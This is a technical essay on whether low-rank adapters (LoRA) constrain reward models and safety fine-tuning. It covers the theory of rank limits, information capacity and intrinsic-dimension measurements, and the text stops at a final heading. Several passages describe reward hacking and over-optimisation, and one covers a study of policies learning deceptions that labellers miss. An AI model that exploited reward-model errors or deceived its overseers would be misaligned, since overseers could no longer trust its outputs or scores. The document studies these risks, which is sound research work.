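# Whether low-rank adapters limit what reward models and safety fine-tunes can represent

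## Low-rank adapters, reward models and safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large language model means training it further on new data. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes those weights and trains a much smaller correction to them, called an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* because full fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, produced a separate 350-gigabyte copy of the model for every task.

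Researchers now use low-rank adapters for two kinds of training important to AI safety. Reward-model training produces a model that scores a response by how much people would prefer it, and safety fine-tuning makes a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. An adapter can change a model only in certain ways, yet safety research often treats a model trained with an adapter as a fair stand-in for one trained without that restriction. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much the restriction limits what the model can learn.

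### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. In a model with about eight billion weights, a typical matrix takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096. Any such matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output direction. The strength of a piece is its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096. Even when it has full rank, twenty strong pieces can account for nearly all of its effect, so researchers often look at all the singular values as well as the rank.

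LoRA caps the rank of the change that fine-tuning makes. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number that the researcher picks. A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those to the d outputs, so BA has rank at most r throughout training. The constant α scales the correction. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is initially zero and training begins from exactly the original model. If both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient and the adapter would never learn. The rank limit applies only to the change, and W' itself will normally still have full rank.

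For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, an adapter with rank r = 16 consists of two matrices, A and B, with 65,536 parameters each. Together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in W.

Most of the saving comes during training, because the usual optimisers store extra numbers for every weight they train. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W, which gives a model that runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another.

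The researcher also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Each layer of a standard language model has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block that processes each position by itself. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually just query and value. On a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 70.4% with rank-8 adapters on the query matrices alone and 73.7% with rank-4 adapters on both query and value, which have the same total number of parameters. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 on query and value only raised the score from 73.4% to 73.5%. Placement mattered more than rank on this test, so the rank alone doesn't fully describe an experiment. Hu and colleagues also warned that a small rank might not work for every task. For example, if a task were in a different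 language from the pre-training data, retraining the whole model could well do better.

### Reward models and the policies they train

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output one number instead of probabilities for the next word. A small added layer, the scalar head, computes this number from the model's final internal state. The number is the score of response y to prompt x and is conventionally written r(x, y). This r is unrelated to the rank r.

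The training data are comparisons, in which a person (or another model) has seen two responses to a prompt and picked one. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. It puts the probability that a judge prefers y to y' at

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), averaged over the dataset, where y is the response the judge chose. A pair ranked correctly with a lead of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round has a loss of 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it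 scores the preferred response higher.

People disagree about which of two responses is better, and this limits the pairwise accuracy a reward model can reach. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human comparisons, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy when those labellers had supplied training data, and 69.6% when they had not. When this limit keeps scores close together, two reward models can tie on pairwise accuracy and still differ a lot on unusual responses.

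The language model that the reward model then trains is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the reason for not stopping there: a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. So developers usually maximise

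r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

averaged over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved, in the probabilities it gives to responses, from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this arrangement, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word).

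Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It is one form of reward hacking, the broader term for getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Human labels are too expensive for measuring it in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the simple method of drawing n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

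d(a − bd)

which climbs, peaks at d = a/2b and then declines. The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. The KL penalty turned out to work much like stopping early: it did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings.

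How far one can safely optimize a policy against a reward model also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. They fully fine-tuned proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Neither of these laws has a term for adapter rank, so they can't be used to predict where the peak would fall for a reward model trained with LoRA.

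An adapter can go on the reward model, the policy, or both. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) put adapters on every attention matrix of both. On text tasks they trained less than 0.1% of the parameters. Peak memory was 43% to 74% of the usual amount for the reward model and 74% to 80% for the policy, and results were close to full fine-tuning on most of their tasks. For safety, the two placements should be considered separately because they could in principle have opposite effects on reward hacking. An adapter on the reward model limits how well the score can follow what people want, which could make reward hacking worse. An adapter on the policy could make it milder by limiting the ways the policy can raise the score, including by exploiting the score's errors.

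### Safety fine-tuning

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, splits safety fine-tuning into a supervised stage and a preference stage. In the supervised stage the developers collect adversarial prompts, pair them with safe answers and train the model to imitate those answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the usual loss as a weighted mix:

λ × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − λ) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

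Without the second part, a model could do well by refusing everything. A larger λ puts more weight on safety, and may cost usefulness.

In the preference stage, Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and optimised the policy against it. Other developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the policy directly on preference comparisons, using a simple classification loss instead of reinforcement learning. With this method, the policy is the only model to put an adapter on, so a single adapter has to both learn the preferences and change the behaviour.

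The choice of training method makes a large difference even in full fine-tuning, where adapter rank plays no part. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fully fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with plain supervised examples, with supervised examples that included reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a form of direct preference training. On a test that includes several jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that the model answers) started at 65.5%. Plain supervised training reduced it to 34.3%, supervised training with safety reasoning to 6.7%, and ORPO to 1.2%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. The ORPO runs used a smaller set of prompts, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap. Still, differences this large would hide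 most effects of an adapter, so a fair test of LoRA has to hold the method fixed and report both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests.

Safety fine-tuning also now targets more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's training for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help is possible within the safety limits. This behaviour is more finely graded than a choice between answering and refusing, so evidence about adapters and plain refusals may not apply to it.

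### Four questions about an adapter

Arguments over whether LoRA is good enough for this work tend to run several questions together.

An adapter can represent a function if some values of A and B, at the given rank and on the given weight matrices, would make the model compute it. If no such values exist, no training run with that rank and placement can succeed. Even if they do exist, we can conclude very little about whether an actual training run will find them.

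A poor LoRA score is weak evidence of a limit on representation unless somebody has tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), because training may fail to find good values for the adapter's weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on prompt-safety classification, the task of sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. An initial test could not establish whether the two methods were equivalent to within two percentage points. A second test used better learning rates and kept every other training setting the same. LoRA gained 1.88 points and finished at 84.45%, against 84.07% for full fine-tuning, which established equivalence within that margin. Its variation between random seeds also fell, from 1.99 points to 0.65. The adapter could represent exactly the same functions in both tests, so the gain came from the change in learning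 rate.

A low-rank adapter may affect behaviour differently on new inputs than on familiar data. This matters especially for reward models, because optimisation steers the policy towards responses unlike the ones that labellers compared. A tight cap on rank could make a reward model miss features that matter only in rare cases, or it could make the model more stable on new inputs by keeping it near its pre-trained state. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

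A model's safety behaviour may wear off when people fine-tune it for their own purposes after release. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked this for models trained further with LoRA on ordinary tasks. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and recovered later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 1-billion-parameter Llama was more harmful, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started out quite harmful, was safer. These experiments added adapters after safety training, so the results do not settle the case where the safety training itself is done with an adapter.

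### Why researchers rely on adapters

Researchers use LoRA because it needs less computing power. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, trains with LoRA, which takes a fraction of the computing resources of standard fine-tuning, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* lists models from 1 billion to 235 billion parameters on the service, which spares researchers from running distributed training themselves. Safety researchers also use LoRA. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to stop models refusing harmless requests, every supervised safety run used LoRA at rank 8, on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. People then apply conclusions from such studies to models that companies may have trained in full.

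In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make preference training more robust to deception. A lie detector, a simple classifier on the model's internal states, flags suspicious responses during preference labelling. Flagged responses go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that tends to prefer lies it cannot spot. The labels train a reward model with a scalar head and a pairwise loss. The reward model then trains a policy, and a controller keeps the policy's KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of responses containing undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The team trained the largest model on a single machine with eight GPUs.

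All three training steps in that study (supervised, reward model and policy) used adapters of rank 256, a "deliberately high rank" meant to approximate full fine-tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an adapter can represent the update full fine-tuning would have made if that update has rank 256 or less, but that training may still take a different path. They expect the adapters to be representative because earlier work found that fine-tuning can succeed with few free parameters and that LoRA's performance levels off well below rank 256. By contrast, they directly tested the effect of compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each to save memory, and found no meaningful difference from 16-bit weights.

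The assumption about rank is plausible, but Hu and colleagues saw performance level off as rank increased on tasks such as database queries, which are quite different from learning when a lie will go unnoticed. Using the same rank at every model size also complicates a study of scale. The smallest Llama model has internal states 2,048 numbers wide and the largest 16,384, so an adapter of rank 256 can act in one direction out of eight in the first and one out of 64 in the second. The adapter therefore becomes more limited relative to the model's width over the same range in which deception falls. Part of that trend could come from the adapters, unless the updates needed are of far lower rank than 256 at every size.

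## Theory: what a low-rank update can express

### One weight matrix

Suppose full fine-tuning would change a weight matrix by Δ, and an adapter of rank r should come as close to Δ as it can. Write the singular values of Δ, the strengths of its pieces, as σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the adapter can do no better than copy the r strongest pieces and leave out the rest. If the error is the sum of the squared differences over all entries of the matrix, this best copy has an error of exactly

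σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + σ_{r+3}² + …

The size of Δ, measured the same way, is the sum of all its squared singular values. The theorem therefore gives the share of an update that an adapter of a given rank cannot capture.

That share depends on how quickly the singular values fall. A common summary is the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

which is never larger than the ordinary rank and equals it when all the pieces have the same strength. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It has full rank, but its stable rank is below 4/3. A rank-1 copy captures at least 75% of it, and a rank-4 copy more than 99.6%.

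The share of an update that a rank-r approximation can capture is at most r divided by the update's stable rank. If an update has a stable rank of 100, a rank-16 adapter misses at least 84% of it. A low stable rank, however, doesn't guarantee that a low-rank approximation will capture most of the update. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.05 has a stable rank of about 11, but a rank-16 approximation captures only 9% of it because most of the matrix's squared norm comes from the many small singular values.

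The Eckart-Young error also gives every direction in the matrix equal importance, even if no input points that way. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) corrects for this in attention layers. An attention layer compares a query computed at one position in the text with keys computed at other positions, then turns the scores into probabilities that determine how much each position counts. The paper weights the update to the query matrix by the inputs and keys that occur in the task before taking singular values. The squared singular values that an adapter leaves out of this weighted update limit how far its attention probabilities can be from the target's.

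The weighting can change which pieces an adapter should keep. Suppose the strongest piece of an update responds only to a direction that never occurs in the task, and a weaker piece affects nearly every input. An unweighted rank-1 copy keeps the strongest piece, which is useless here, while a weighted one keeps the weaker piece. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can move its stable rank to the highest or lowest possible value. So one can't determine the rank a task needs from the trained weights alone.

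Conangla Planes's results are more useful for showing that a rank is enough than for showing that it is too small. The upper and lower bounds on the error differ by a factor of about 20,000 for one illustrative choice of constants. The bounds also cover only error in the attention probabilities, which later layers can amplify or cancel.

### A toy reward model

A tiny reward model can illustrate the effect of rank. Suppose it represents each response internally as the list (h, s, 0, 0), where h is helpfulness, s is safety, and the last two places are empty. Two frozen layers pass this list on unchanged, and a frozen scoring step outputs the smaller of the last two numbers, which is always 0 before fine-tuning. The score should be the smaller of h and s, so that great helpfulness can't make up for poor safety. Fine-tuning therefore has to copy h into the third place and s into the fourth.

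If only one layer has an adapter, the required update consists of two equally strong pieces, one for each copy. The update has stable rank 2, and a rank-1 adapter can capture only half of this update. A rank-1 adapter computes one number from the state, c₁h + c₂s, and writes multiples of it into the empty places.

Now write each response as (h, s), and suppose a judge prefers (2, 2) to (1, 1), and prefers (1, 1) to both (3, 0) and (0, 3). Scoring (2, 2) above (1, 1) is possible only if c₁ + c₂ is positive and the score rises with the mix, or if both signs are reversed, which gives the same scores. Scoring (1, 1) above (3, 0) and (0, 3) then requires c₁ + c₂ to be greater than 3c₁ and greater than 3c₂. Adding these two conditions gives

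2(c₁ + c₂) > 3(c₁ + c₂)

which no positive number satisfies. So no training run, at any learning rate, can make this adapter fit all three comparisons.

A rank-1 adapter on each of the two layers solves the problem. The adapter on the earlier layer copies h into the third place, and the one on the later layer copies s into the fourth. If the adapters are B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, and I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, the two layers together compute

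(I + B₂A₂)(I + B₁A₁) = I + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₂A₂B₁A₁

The last term is zero because the later adapter does not read from where the earlier one writes. The remaining terms give exactly the rank-2 update required for the score.

A low-rank adapter can miss half of an update and still produce the same score. Suppose the scoring step added the last two numbers instead of taking the smaller one. A rank-1 adapter could then write the average of h and s into both places, and the score would be h + s, the same as with the full update. The adapter would still miss half of the update by the Eckart-Young measure.

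A frozen-backbone classifier leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small head on its features. With a linear head, the toy model can output only c₁h + c₂s, so it fails on the same three comparisons for the same reason. A linear head can reweight the features that the model already computes, but it can't make new ones. An adapter inside the model can, because later layers process its output. In practice, a language model's final state holds thousands of features, and if one of them already resembles "the smaller of helpfulness and safety", the frozen backbone will work well.

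Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove an extreme version of this contrast for a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below) with random weights. If the first layer stays frozen, then with probability 1, retraining all the later layers cannot make the network match a one-layer target network. Low-rank adapters on every layer can match it exactly with far fewer trainable parameters. However, random features are the worst case for a frozen backbone, and pre-trained features are much better.

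### Ranks that guarantee success

In the toy model, the ranks of the two adapters add up, and Zeng and Lee show that this holds in general for stacks of linear layers. Rank-R adapters on L layers can produce a combined change of rank RL. If the whole stack needs a change E, the smallest possible error, measured by the largest singular value of the part of E that the adapters miss, is σ_{RL+1}(E), the (RL+1)-th singular value of E. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible, which random matrices are with probability 1.

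They then extend it to fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A frozen network can match any smaller target network of the same width exactly if

R ≥ width × (depth of the target / depth of the frozen network)

The proof assigns a group of frozen layers to each layer of the target. Large bias terms keep all the ReLU units switched on in every layer of the group except the last, so those layers act linearly and the rule about adding ranks applies. If the frozen network is 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep and the target has 4 layers, the required rank is 512.

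For transformers, the type of network that language models use, a rank of half the embedding size (the width of the internal state) is sufficient to match any target transformer of the same size. The adapters go mainly on the attention matrices. With an embedding size of 4,096, the sufficient rank is 2,048. An adapter of that rank on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, as many as the matrix itself, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of trained parameters. Ranks used in practice are far lower. *Tina* (2025), which trained small reasoning models, used rank 32, and even the "deliberately high" rank of Hollinsworth and colleagues was 256.

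Ordinary adapters may still be large enough despite this gap, because the theorem covers every possible target, including models that have nothing in common with the frozen one, whereas fine-tuning usually aims at something close to the original model. The required rank falls as the difference between the two models gets simpler. In Zeng and Lee's experiments with networks 16 units wide, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts, and a frozen model with relevant pre-training needed a lower rank. At small ranks, gradient training on the ReLU networks reached a lower error than the adapters constructed in the proof. The transformer theorem also leaves out the skip connections that all large language models use to carry each layer's input past it.

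Zeng and Lee prove only that good adapters exist. Training might still get stuck in a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though better settings exist. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) studies this problem in a linearised regime, where the model's outputs change in proportion to the change in its weights. This approximation is fair when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and earlier experiments found that it holds for many but not all language tasks.

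For N training examples and K outputs per example, Jang and colleagues prove two things. Full fine-tuning always has a best solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. And if the adapter's rank satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 > KN

then LoRA has no spurious local minima, once a tiny random term has been added to the loss. The rank therefore has to grow roughly as √N. The reason comes down to counting. The training data impose KN conditions on the update, and a solution of rank r has r(r + 1)/2 degrees of freedom that matter. As long as there are more degrees of freedom than conditions, one can shift the solution without changing any prediction until one of its pieces disappears and its rank drops.

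With 32 examples and two labels, as in the paper's language experiments, the condition gives a rank of 11. In those experiments, LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but took longer at lower ranks. For preference data, each comparison depends on one difference between scores, so K = 1, and 400,000 comparisons give a rank of 894. Safety researchers rarely use ranks that high, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover their reward models. It doesn't imply that lower ranks fail, either, because the condition is sufficient but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

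*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) drops the linear approximation. It instead assumes that full fine-tuning has a best solution of rank no higher than the adapter's, and that the loss is well behaved around it. Under these assumptions, training ends either at a best solution or at a spurious one with high rank and large weights, which researchers should be able to notice. Spurious solutions are unlikely because LoRA training starts from a zero update and usually includes weight decay, which pulls A and B towards zero.

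How realistic it is to assume a low-rank solution depends partly on the training settings, and a single task may have good solutions of very different ranks. Kim and colleagues measured the rank of the best full fine-tuning solution on SST-2, a sentiment classification task. Without regularisation, the highest rank in an adapted matrix was 749. When they added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which has the same effect as weight decay on A and B, the rank fell to 107 at a strength of 0.001, to 5 at 0.005 and to 1 at 0.1.

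These theorems also provide little information about how rank affects learning from a limited number of examples. Jang and colleagues bound the error on new data from the same source, but their bound depends on the size of the ideal update and N and doesn't include the adapter's rank. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, too low a rank leaves an error that more data can't remove, while unnecessary rank makes the estimate noisier. A rank high enough to guarantee a perfect fit could therefore be a poor choice when examples are limited.

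### Counting bits

A different way to judge an adapter's size is to compare the information it can hold with the information that training supplies. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman with the company, makes this comparison for reinforcement learning. In the standard method, called policy gradient, the update from one response is

G = S × Adv

Here S is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is a single number measuring how much better than average the response scored. S depends on the policy and the response but not on the rule that assigns rewards, so the update carries information about that rule only through Adv. A number with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the update carries about one bit per response, however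 long the response is.

One Thinking Machines Lab experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits of reward information at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter, the lowest rank possible, has about 3 million parameters when applied to every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found that neural networks can store around 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter can hold almost 19 times the information in the rewards. The lab therefore expected low ranks to be enough for reinforcement learning, and its training results were consistent with this.

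Later measurements on adapters support the 2-bit figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter on Qwen2.5 models and up to 3.4 on a smaller model. At 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Placement also affects capacity. For the same number of parameters, adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as those on attention matrices, and more than four times as much on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise found that memorisation improves with rank, although low ranks can store more per parameter.

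Reinforcement learning may need far fewer parameters than even a rank-1 adapter has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single parameter. With 13 trained parameters (208 bits), a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. A change of 208 bits can't contain much new knowledge of mathematics, so the training must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had.

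Thinking Machines Lab did not apply its argument to reward models, but it extends to them easily. For a comparison between responses y and y', let D be the difference between their scores. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is a multiple of the gradient of D. The two texts and the current weights fix the gradient of D, so the label only determines which of two possible multipliers applies. Each label therefore supplies at most one bit about the judge's preferences, and 400,000 labels supply at most 400,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has room for about 6 million bits, which is 15 times that maximum, and a rank-16 adapter would have room for 240 times that maximum.

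Supervised safety fine-tuning supplies more information per example because the model imitates whole answers. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss on language data at around one bit per token. At that rate, memorising 10,000 safe answers of 200 tokens each word for word would take up to 2 million bits. That still fits in the same rank-1 adapter, but it is five times as much as for 400,000 preference labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* similarly found that, at equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as GRPO, a common policy-gradient method.

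### Why capacity is not enough

In the toy reward model, an adapter can have more than enough capacity to store the labels and still be unable to fit them. The three comparisons carry at most three bits. A rank-1 adapter on one layer has eight parameters, which could hold 16 bits at 2 bits each, but no values of those parameters give the right order. The bit count gives an upper bound on how many different sets of labels an adapter could fit, but which sets it can fit depends on its rank, its placement and the frozen layers around it.

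Spare capacity can also do harm. The reward models for InstructGPT failed to predict labellers' preferences in more than a quarter of comparisons, and some of those labels will have been mistakes or matters of taste. An adapter with enough capacity to fit every label can memorise these too, which would raise its training accuracy but might make its scores for new responses worse.

A perfect fit to good labels does not determine what the reward model has learned. If the better response in each pair of a dataset is also the longer one, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length would both fit every label, and a small adapter might have enough capacity for either. Their scores would diverge once a policy began to optimise the reward, because padding an answer is easier than improving it. Which of the two models training produces depends on the features the frozen model already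 has and on settings such as the learning rate, not on the number of bits in the labels.

Theory gives some reason to think that training fewer weights can help on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a linear model with good pre-trained features under a large distribution shift, where new inputs differ a lot from the training inputs. Compared with training only the head (the final layer) on frozen features, full fine-tuning does better on familiar inputs and worse on the new ones. It changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, and the head adapts to those changes, so it no longer matches the features in other directions. An adapter lies somewhere between full fine-tuning and training only the head, but the analysis does not cover LoRA. The advantage of frozen features also disappears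 if the pre-trained features are poor.

Good results on new data from the same source don't establish that an adapter has recovered the true update either. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, calculate exactly how a rank-1 adapter learns in a simplified attention layer where the true update is known. In some settings, when fine-tuning reuses texts that the model memorised in pre-training, test error is an unreliable guide to how closely the learned update matches the true one.

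The weighting by inputs that Conangla Planes introduced for attention suggests how a rank limit could stay hidden in a reward model. Suppose the ideal update has a piece of strength 1 that matters for every response, and a piece of strength 3 that matters for one response in 10,000. On average, the common piece contributes 1 to the squared effect of the update, and the rare piece contributes 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009. A rank-1 adapter that leaves out the rare piece misses less than 0.1% of the effect, which no test on held-out comparisons would detect. If the policy then learns to write the rare kind of response half the time, the rare piece contributes 4.5, and the adapter misses 82% of the effect. Full fine-tuning can represent both pieces, but a set of 400,000 responses would contain only about 40 rare examples, so it might learn the rare piece badly or not at all.

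## Measurements of how many dimensions fine-tuning uses

Besides proving worst-case theorems, researchers have measured how many degrees of freedom fine-tuning needs on particular tasks. The best-known measure is intrinsic dimension, which people often cite to explain why LoRA works.

### Training in a random subspace

Suppose a network has D weights with starting values θ₀. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained such networks with only d free numbers, by setting

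θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a frozen D × d matrix of random numbers, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z, so every weight can move, but only in d fixed combinations. The experimenter repeats the training with increasing values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

Li and colleagues explain intrinsic dimension with a problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The weights in the first group have to sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution, and a random ten-dimensional subspace is enough to find a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore the number of conditions a solution has to meet, however many weights there are. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*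 (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one.

Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Balancing a pole took 4 dimensions, and playing the video game Pong from the screen image took 6,000. Memorising random labels for 50,000 digit images took 190,000 dimensions, so the method can also detect tasks that need many free parameters.

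They chose 90% because the dimension needed to match ordinary training fully was unstable and could come close to D. For safety training, 90% is a loose standard. If full fine-tuning makes a model refuse 99% of harmful requests, a model could meet the threshold by refusing only 89.1%, which means it would comply with 10.9% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

### Language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pre-trained language models, with the pre-trained weights as θ₀. Storing P for 1,000 dimensions of RoBERTa-Large, a model with about 355 million weights, would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random projection that can be applied without storing the whole matrix. They also learned a scale for each layer's update and counted those scales as part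 of d.

Two of their tasks ask whether a pair of texts means the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. The intrinsic dimensions were:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling over the 200,000 updates, although pre-training never used the six datasets. Harder tasks had higher intrinsic dimensions throughout. On MRPC, larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but this comparison used existing models with different pre-training methods, because training a matched series was too expensive.

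All of these models are tiny by current standards, and later work suggests that the figures depend heavily on the method of measurement. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension at which half of training runs reach a set loss. For bert-tiny, a small pre-trained model, on the sentiment task SST-2, it was roughly 1,800 to 2,600, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the trainable weights. For a small image classifier, it was 3,072 with one kind of random projection and 6,144 with another. In their experiments with small image classifiers, test accuracy kept rising well past the dimension at which half the runs reached the set loss. Cheng and colleagues warn against extending the bert-tiny result to large language models.

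How a dataset's answers are written can matter even more. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K maths problems with the solutions written in 14 different ways. They replaced the random subspace with LoRA and looked for the smallest adapter that reached a common level of training accuracy. It had 1.49 million parameters when the solutions were short programs, 2.05 million for ordinary worked solutions, 533 million for terse equations and 5.2 billion for bare answers. (The last figure can exceed the size of the model because a full-rank adapter has about twice as many parameters as the square matrices it adapts.) A reward model with a scalar head also outputs its score without written reasoning, so low figures from tasks with worked solutions may not carry over to it.

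### Few dimensions can still mean high rank

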